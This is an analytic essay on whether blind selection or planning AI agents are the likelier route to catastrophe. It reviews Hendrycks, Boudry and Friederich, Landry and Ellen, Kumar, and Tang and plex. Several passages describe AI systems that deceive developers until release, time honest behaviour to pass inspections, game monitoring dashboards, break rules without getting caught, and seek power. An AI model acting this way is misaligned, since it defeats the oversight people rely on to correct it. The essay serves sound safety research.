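If wages fell to a small part of national income but people without shares continued to live well, *Gradual Disempowerment* would look less convincing as a prediction of poverty, though not as a prediction of lost influence. A fall in consumption as a share of GDP would prove little, because Christiano also expects an automated economy to invest most of what it produces. Measuring what people can buy, separately for those who own AI companies and those who do not, would be more informative.

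An experiment could separate competition from misalignment more directly. Researchers would put AI agents in charge of simulated companies that share a limited supply of clean water, which their human owners need to survive. They would train some agents to serve their owners and others only to increase production. They would also vary how quickly a slow company loses business and whether companies may make binding agreements. The results would support Christiano's view if owners with faithful agents kept their water even under fierce competition, and Critch's if those owners lost it unless binding agreements were allowed.

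The experiment could not show whether real boards would listen to a warning, but company records could help. When a company removes a human approval step, researchers could record whether its AI objected, what the board did, how much growth the company gained, and whether it later managed to restore the step.

Rising wages alone would not be reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who saw only the rise would conclude that workers were benefiting, which would be true until shortly before they lost their income.

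## Whether selection or individual intelligence is the likelier route to catastrophe

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether competition could ruin people even if their machines did what those people wanted. Their dispute is part of a broader question about what determines how the future turns out. Ramana Kumar, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Intelligence or Evolution?* (2021) whether an outcome came about because someone was trying to produce it, or because selective forces favoured it without anyone trying.

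### Was anyone trying?

Kumar was highly uncertain which explanation would fit the future better. In favour of intelligence, he noted that people often get what they want by planning for it, and that many attribute humanity's huge effect on the planet to this ability. In theory, too, a rational agent takes the actions it expects to achieve its goals and keeps improving the beliefs behind those expectations, so the more capable it becomes, the more closely events should match what it wants. Kumar warned that both arguments leave out what happens when many such agents compete.

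In favour of evolution, he pointed out that it already explains much of the world, including which creatures and ideas are common, and that the world looks more like a competitive marketplace than a single decision-maker. This competition can continue only if no agent gets far ahead of the rest and the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from single cells to civilisations, stops somewhere.

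Some cases fit both explanations. One commenter described a case where some people want something to happen, others try to prevent it, and it happens. The winners' intelligence may explain this, or an impersonal process may have favored their side, for example by making one idea more popular. Kumar answered that if the same group anticipates its opponents and keeps getting its way, intelligence is the better explanation. Another commenter thought markets were a mixture of the two, since customers choose what to buy, but Kumar counted them as evolution because no unified actor causes the overall result.

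Kumar's "evolution" is therefore much broader than selection. Under his distinction, the blackout in Spain counts as evolution because nobody was trying to cause it. But the relays didn't reproduce or inherit anything, so the blackout isn't evidence that selection is dangerous.

### Competition and selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case for selection in 2023. He argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because different users want different systems, developers base new systems on old ones, and some systems spread more than others. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, by which Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others, with or without intent. If competition is too fierce for developers to hold back, the most influential AI systems will probably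 be selfish.

Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Agents that a business can't easily switch off will also tend to stay in use longer. Nobody has to want either trait for it to become more common. Hendrycks added that how far selection goes depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and software generations can be very short.

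In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. The conditions are a minimum, and a process that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. This idea comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations on several scales, such as how accurately traits are copied. In a typical Darwinian population, traits pass from a few parents to their offspring and change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch.

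The most important difference is that people direct the process. Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a definition of selection that includes breeding but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They think AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

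Hendrycks could answer that competition leaves developers unable to make this decision themselves. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed. Nuclear power also became safer under commercial pressure and strict regulation.

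Aviation is a favourable example because the passengers who choose an airline are also the people who die in its crashes. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river faces no such pressure from its customers. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Their reply refutes the claim that selection makes AI selfish by default, but it gives little reason to think AI would be safe for people whom the breeders are willing to harm.

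### Can a breeder be fooled?

Selection by AI developers need not be blind, even though they often can't tell how a modern system reaches its decisions. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders produced tame animals long before anyone knew about DNA. A breeder can select for a trait without understanding its cause, although this ignorance has sometimes led to nasty surprises, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

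Hidden traits are a bigger problem, because an AI that knows what its developers are looking for could behave well until they release it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selfishness to evolve in a truly Darwinian way, AI systems would also have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

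This is a fair reply about the origin of selfishness, but a single deceptive system could be dangerous however it arose. Boudry and Friederich agree, but their argument doesn't cover that danger. They also set aside the well-known argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, since it can't achieve the goal otherwise. So even if they weaken the case that selection is dangerous, individual intelligence may still pose much of the same danger.

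They agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make advanced AI systems both selfish and dangerous, but only if the systems "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money.

### Effects that no controller can track

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make the stronger claim that even a well-meaning AI could not prevent harmful selection among its own parts. In *Substrate Needs Convergence*, they limit their theory to machine systems that can sustain themselves without people, and to the long term. They contend that no such system could be compatible with biological life over that period, even in principle.

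Ellen sets out the argument in *The convergent dynamic we missed*:

1. A self-sufficient AI consists of many pieces of hardware and software. They wear out or become outdated, so the AI has to keep making new ones, and the new ones differ from the old.
2. Each part affects its surroundings in countless ways. Some of these effects happen to help parts of that kind last or multiply, so those parts become more common.
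3. The AI can correct only the effects that it can detect, model and act on. Selection works on all of them.
4. Machines need different conditions from people. Making chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C, for instance, and chips run best when very cold. The surroundings therefore drift towards what suits machines, and eventually people can't survive in them.

Ellen adds that correcting errors may make matters worse. If the AI removes every part whose harmful effects it can detect, the harmful parts it can't detect remain and can then spread. He compares this with *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but can't find and remove it.

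A commenter under Ellen's essay objected that engineering already works much faster than selection. An AI could run many copies of itself that continually check one another's software and switch off any copy with an error. It could also keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. If these measures failed, an AI that cared about people could notice the problem and shut itself down.

Ellen replied that engineers design for the functions they think of, while selection acts on every interaction with the environment. A camera took far less time to develop than an eye, but it doesn't heal or clean itself. He also argued that a method for catching flipped bits won't catch a neural network's false beliefs. He is right, because an exact check can confirm that a program is the one its owner approved, but not that the owner was right to approve it.

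The step from limited control to extinction is much weaker. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking every molecule of air. An AI with the goal of keeping people alive would similarly have to keep certain important quantities within bounds, such as the oxygen in the air and the toxins in the water. Ellen anticipates this and says that innumerable subtler conditions matter too. But a proof of impossibility would have to show that the untracked effects would push these conditions in a harmful direction faster than a capable controller could respond, and he doesn't show this.

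### A planet changed without minds

Life has already changed the Earth's chemistry in roughly the way Ellen fears. Cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that use sunlight to split water, release oxygen as waste. For a long time iron and volcanic gases reacted with this oxygen and removed it. About 2.4 billion years ago oxygen began to build up in the air, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. It was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time, although fossils from the period are too scarce to show how many kinds died out.

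Selection explains why cyanobacteria became common, since they could get what they needed from water, which was almost everywhere. The oxygen they released was a by-product, so their success doesn't show that selection favoured poisoning the air, and no cell had to predict or intend the effects. The rise in oxygen is good evidence that replicators without minds can transform a planet, and that the harm may fall mainly on organisms that didn't cause it.

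Oxygen may have taken about 200 million years to become a permanent part of the atmosphere. Landry estimates that self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in under 500 years, at least 400,000 times as fast. Ellen argues that machines would be faster because they would start with working functions instead of evolving them from nothing, can copy code almost instantly, and can have new hardware built in factories in days to months. These are good reasons to expect a faster process, but none of them yields a figure of 500 years.

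Even 500 years would give people far longer to respond than the operators in Spain had. Unlike the cyanobacteria's neighbours, people could measure a slow change in the air and agree to act on it, as long as they kept enough power over the machines to do so.

### How a coalition could become an individual

Selection might also make a network dangerous by turning it into an agent. *Fruit of Preterition* (2026), an essay from the MATS research training programme, calls its account of how this could happen "coalitional Darwinism". The account begins with chance. In a small population, a slightly better variant may die out through bad luck, so selection can reliably favour an advantage s only if

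$$|s| \times N \geq 1$$

where N is the effective size of the population. In a population of 1,000, luck swamps any advantage smaller than about 0.1%.

Selection can also produce something that resembles foresight. In the essay's example, tribes live either in the Gardens or on the Heath. In each generation, a Garden tribe has a 99% chance of growing tenfold and a 1% chance of dying out, while a Heath tribe always grows by a tenth. Garden tribes are far more numerous at first, but each has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000. If some Heath tribes survive the early competition, they are eventually the only ones left. Selection can then favour Heath tribes whose descendants never move to the Gardens, even though no tribe has calculated the risk.

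The same process can commit organisms to cooperation. When organisms that can cooperate or cheat live in many separate patches, cheats do best within a patch, but patches of cooperators do better than patches of cheats. A patch can become an individual if it evolves ways to keep out cheats from elsewhere, police those that arise inside, and suppress competition among its members. The members then reproduce only together, so selection acts on the patch as a whole, and they are somewhat like its genes. Policing matters so much because the members don't have to be related.

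Policing is never complete. Suppose that a member can gain an advantage s by doing r × s of damage to its group. This kind of cheating can persist when

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{members}}} \leq s \leq \frac{1}{r \times N_{\text{groups}}}$$

With a million members, a thousand groups and r equal to 1, cheating can persist if a member's gain from it is between one in a million and one in a thousand. A gain in that range is large enough for selection to favour the cheats, but the damage is too small for selection among groups to remove them.

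This formula counts against the idea that whole AI networks will evolve into agents. If ten networks compete, selection among them can reliably act only on differences of about 10% or more, while selection among a million agents inside them can act on differences as small as one in a million. The agents should therefore evolve ways to exploit their network much faster than networks evolve ways to control their agents, unless people or planning agents police them.

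The essay claims only that such effects can exist in principle. It uses simple models with fixed generations and constant advantages, and is mainly a step towards a theory of what happens inside neural networks. Coalitions can become individuals, as in our own bodies, whose cells mostly reproduce together. But nothing tied the members' reproduction together in the populations of language-model agents that researchers have studied so far.

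### What planning adds

Volkswagen installed software in its cars that recognised emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. Hendrycks uses the case to show that a test may reward people for passing it rather than for the behaviour it is meant to measure. The case also illustrates the advantage of planning. Volkswagen's engineers understood the test, predicted what would satisfy it, and wrote a program to do that, so the company did not have to build thousands of cars with random engine settings and keep the ones that passed.

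Selection could eventually have produced the same trick, but only through trial and error, as it did with Tierra's parasites. A planning agent could do nothing suspicious until it was too strong to stop. Hendrycks himself contrasts AI with radiation from a nuclear accident, which may spread but does not plan against the people containing it. This ability to plan is a reason to fear intelligence, whether or not selection produced it.

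A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in every respect, might even end selection, which requires variation. A commenter under Kumar's essay argued that it would not want descendants with different goals and could prevent them with error-correcting codes. The commenter thought perfect copying might take as little as 0.001% of the AI's resources. The simplest such code stores every bit three times and uses the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion. Better codes reduce errors much further with less extra storage.

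Another commenter replied that such codes preserve stored data but do not guarantee that an AI will keep the same goals after it learns to reason differently. The defender of the idea expected very few risky upgrades, because an AI that valued its goals would avoid endangering them. That may be true of an AI that already knows how to upgrade itself safely, but nobody has shown that safe upgrades are possible. An AI under pressure from rivals might also risk an unsafe upgrade.

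Boudry and Friederich reach a similar conclusion from history. People and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, and people control most of the livestock's breeding. Intelligence has been taking over from blind selection for centuries, so a greater intelligence would probably take over more. They call this argument speculative. It is plausible for a single dominant AI, but if many independent AI systems compete, none of them may be able to direct the evolution of the whole group.

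### Could the internet wake up?

A network might also become intelligent without selection among networks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether the internet could "wake up" as a unified mind. One objection is that machine intelligence is hard to build even on purpose, so it is very unlikely to appear by accident.

In the version Bostrom thinks is more plausible, many people improve search methods, software agents and the rules by which those agents interact. After years of this, the network might lack only one ingredient, and adding it could produce a superintelligence. He notes that this scenario merges with the ordinary one in which people develop artificial general intelligence. The intelligence would come from engineering, even if nobody had planned the final result.

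This case is hard to classify by Kumar's test. Nobody was trying to create the mind, but once it existed, it could try to produce outcomes of its own. The danger would then come mainly from an intelligent agent. Size and connections alone would not be enough to create one. In Watts's model, a failure can spread through a large network, but no part of the model, however many nodes it has, compares possible actions by their effects on a goal.

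### Cooperation or power-seeking

Kumar's distinction is hardest to apply when many intelligent agents compete. In 2025 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, discussed this situation with an AI safety researcher known as plex. Tang hoped that people and AI systems could merge into stable, cooperating communities, much as the ancestors of mitochondria merged with larger cells and came to supply them with energy. plex expected the more powerful agents to drop human involvement because it slows them down.

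They used the example of the spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Each ship has a superintelligent Mind that looks after its human passengers. plex argued that if the Minds competed for power, those that used fewer resources on people would gradually win. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 people would not help much, because each Mind would look for the way to comply that used the fewest resources. Tang agreed that a community that cares for its people can lose to one that puts everything into growth, unless someone can punish the growing one.

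Tang and plex therefore disagreed about whether enforcement could work without a single authority. Tang thought the largest players could police the rest, especially if technology made defence easier than attack, and that communities could use public dashboards to show where AI systems were departing from what people wanted. plex replied that hiding a move towards power-seeking is easier than detecting it, and that capable systems would learn to produce good readings on any dashboard.

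Tang and plex used the global ban on Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer, as a test case. plex said that companies gave Freon up because replacements were available and cheap, and that nobody has held back a technology as valuable as advanced AI. Tang answered that governments set a deadline before the replacements were viable at scale, which forced companies to develop them. Tang seems right that regulation can push companies to develop alternatives, but the case does not show that governments would accept the much larger sacrifice of holding back advanced AI.

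Elsewhere, Tang cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that wheat domesticated farmers while they were domesticating it, and suggests that a slower community can align a faster one in the same way. Wheat has changed how people live, but its influence lasts because people still eat it. Horses also shaped human life for thousands of years, but farmers replaced them once tractors could do the work. Mitochondria have lasted because cells need them, but they have lost nearly all their independence, and those in humans keep only 37 genes of their own.

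Both examples suggest that cooperation between unequal partners can last while the stronger one depends on the weaker. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end this kind of dependence on people. If it does, Tang's communities will need effective policing, which coalitional Darwinism also requires before a group can become an individual.

### Selection among agents that plan

Selection and planning can also work together. Agents devise new strategies, and those that compete successfully gain money, computing power and imitators. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the AI agents in use secretly break rules to increase profits, and that they leave 10% more successors than honest agents do. The ratio of cheats to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 10% each generation, so cheats are the majority after 49 generations. This takes about four years if owners replace their agents monthly, and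 49 years if they replace them annually.

Inspection can reverse the result. If owners find and remove a tenth of the cheats in each generation, a cheat leaves only 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 successors for every one that an honest agent leaves, so the cheats slowly disappear. This is domestication as Boudry and Friederich describe it. Even weak inspection is enough when the advantage of cheating is small.

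Now suppose that one cheat in 10,000 has a trait that always fools the inspectors. Its descendants increase at the full rate and reach a majority after about 145 generations, or 12 years with monthly replacement. This is Ellen's point about undetectable variants. But if the cheats can plan, they don't need to wait for a rare variant to spread. Even in the first generation, any cheat that works out when the inspection will take place can behave honestly until it is over.

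The calculation assumes that cheating always gives an advantage and that the inspectors never improve. Neither is certain, and people can also plan. But it shows that selection and intelligence depend on each other less than people on either side sometimes suggest. Selection can spread cheating that no agent understands, and a planning agent can evade inspection even if none of its ancestors did.

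Yudkowsky's argument that selection among firms is too weak to build complex designs matters less in this mixed case, because intelligent agents supply the designs and competition only has to select among them. Christiano's objection still applies in full, since competition rewards efficient production and an agent can be efficient while serving its owners faithfully. The mixed view predicts harm only where an agent loses enough influence by serving people or obeying the rules that protect them.

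When a commenter asked Kumar why both explanations couldn't be true, he replied that this would mean the evolutionary explanation had won, because no intelligence would ever make selection irrelevant. That is true only if the competition never ends. An agent or an alliance could win it, prevent new rivals from arising, and then decide the outcome. Selection and intelligence would then both help explain who won, but intelligence alone would explain what happened afterwards.

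### Comparing the routes

The routes differ in what they need and in how much evidence supports them:

| | Selection without planning | A planning agent | Selection among planning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours in Tierra, and perhaps 200 million years for oxygen in the air | Possibly within one generation | New methods appear quickly but may take many generations to spread |
| Inheritance | Essential, with some variation between copies | Not needed if the agent itself lasts | Needed, but agents can imitate one another as well as copy themselves |
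| Response to resistance | Variants that survive the defence spread | The agent can prepare in advance | Both |
| Present evidence | Strong for microbes and simple programs, very weak for whole networks | Strong for people, limited for AI | Some from firms, little from AI |

Of the three, selection without planning has the best record of changing a planet but is the least likely to cause a catastrophe soon. So far it has either acted quickly in a confined setting, as in Tierra, or changed the planet very slowly, as with the rise of oxygen. Self-copying AI programs that escaped human control could act quickly and on a large scale, but they would probably be intelligent too.

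A planning agent doesn't need generations of selection, and it can prepare for a countermeasure before anyone tries it. This makes it the more likely source of a sudden catastrophe, provided that one agent or a small group becomes much more capable than everyone trying to stop it. Whether that will happen is uncertain, and much of the argument about superintelligence rests on extrapolation from humans. Current evidence is more limited, but it shows AI agents causing harm without a history of selection for it. METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack in July 2026. They did so during a single test, which left little time for selection among them.

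If no agent gains such a lead, the mixed route becomes more likely. It could be slower and harder to notice, since replacing an AI system with a slightly more ruthless one may look like an ordinary business decision. Developers could watch for it by recording why customers replace one AI system with another and whether the replacement breaks more rules. They could also check successive versions with tests they have never used before. If the harm shows up only in the new tests, the developers have been selecting for agents that pass the old ones.
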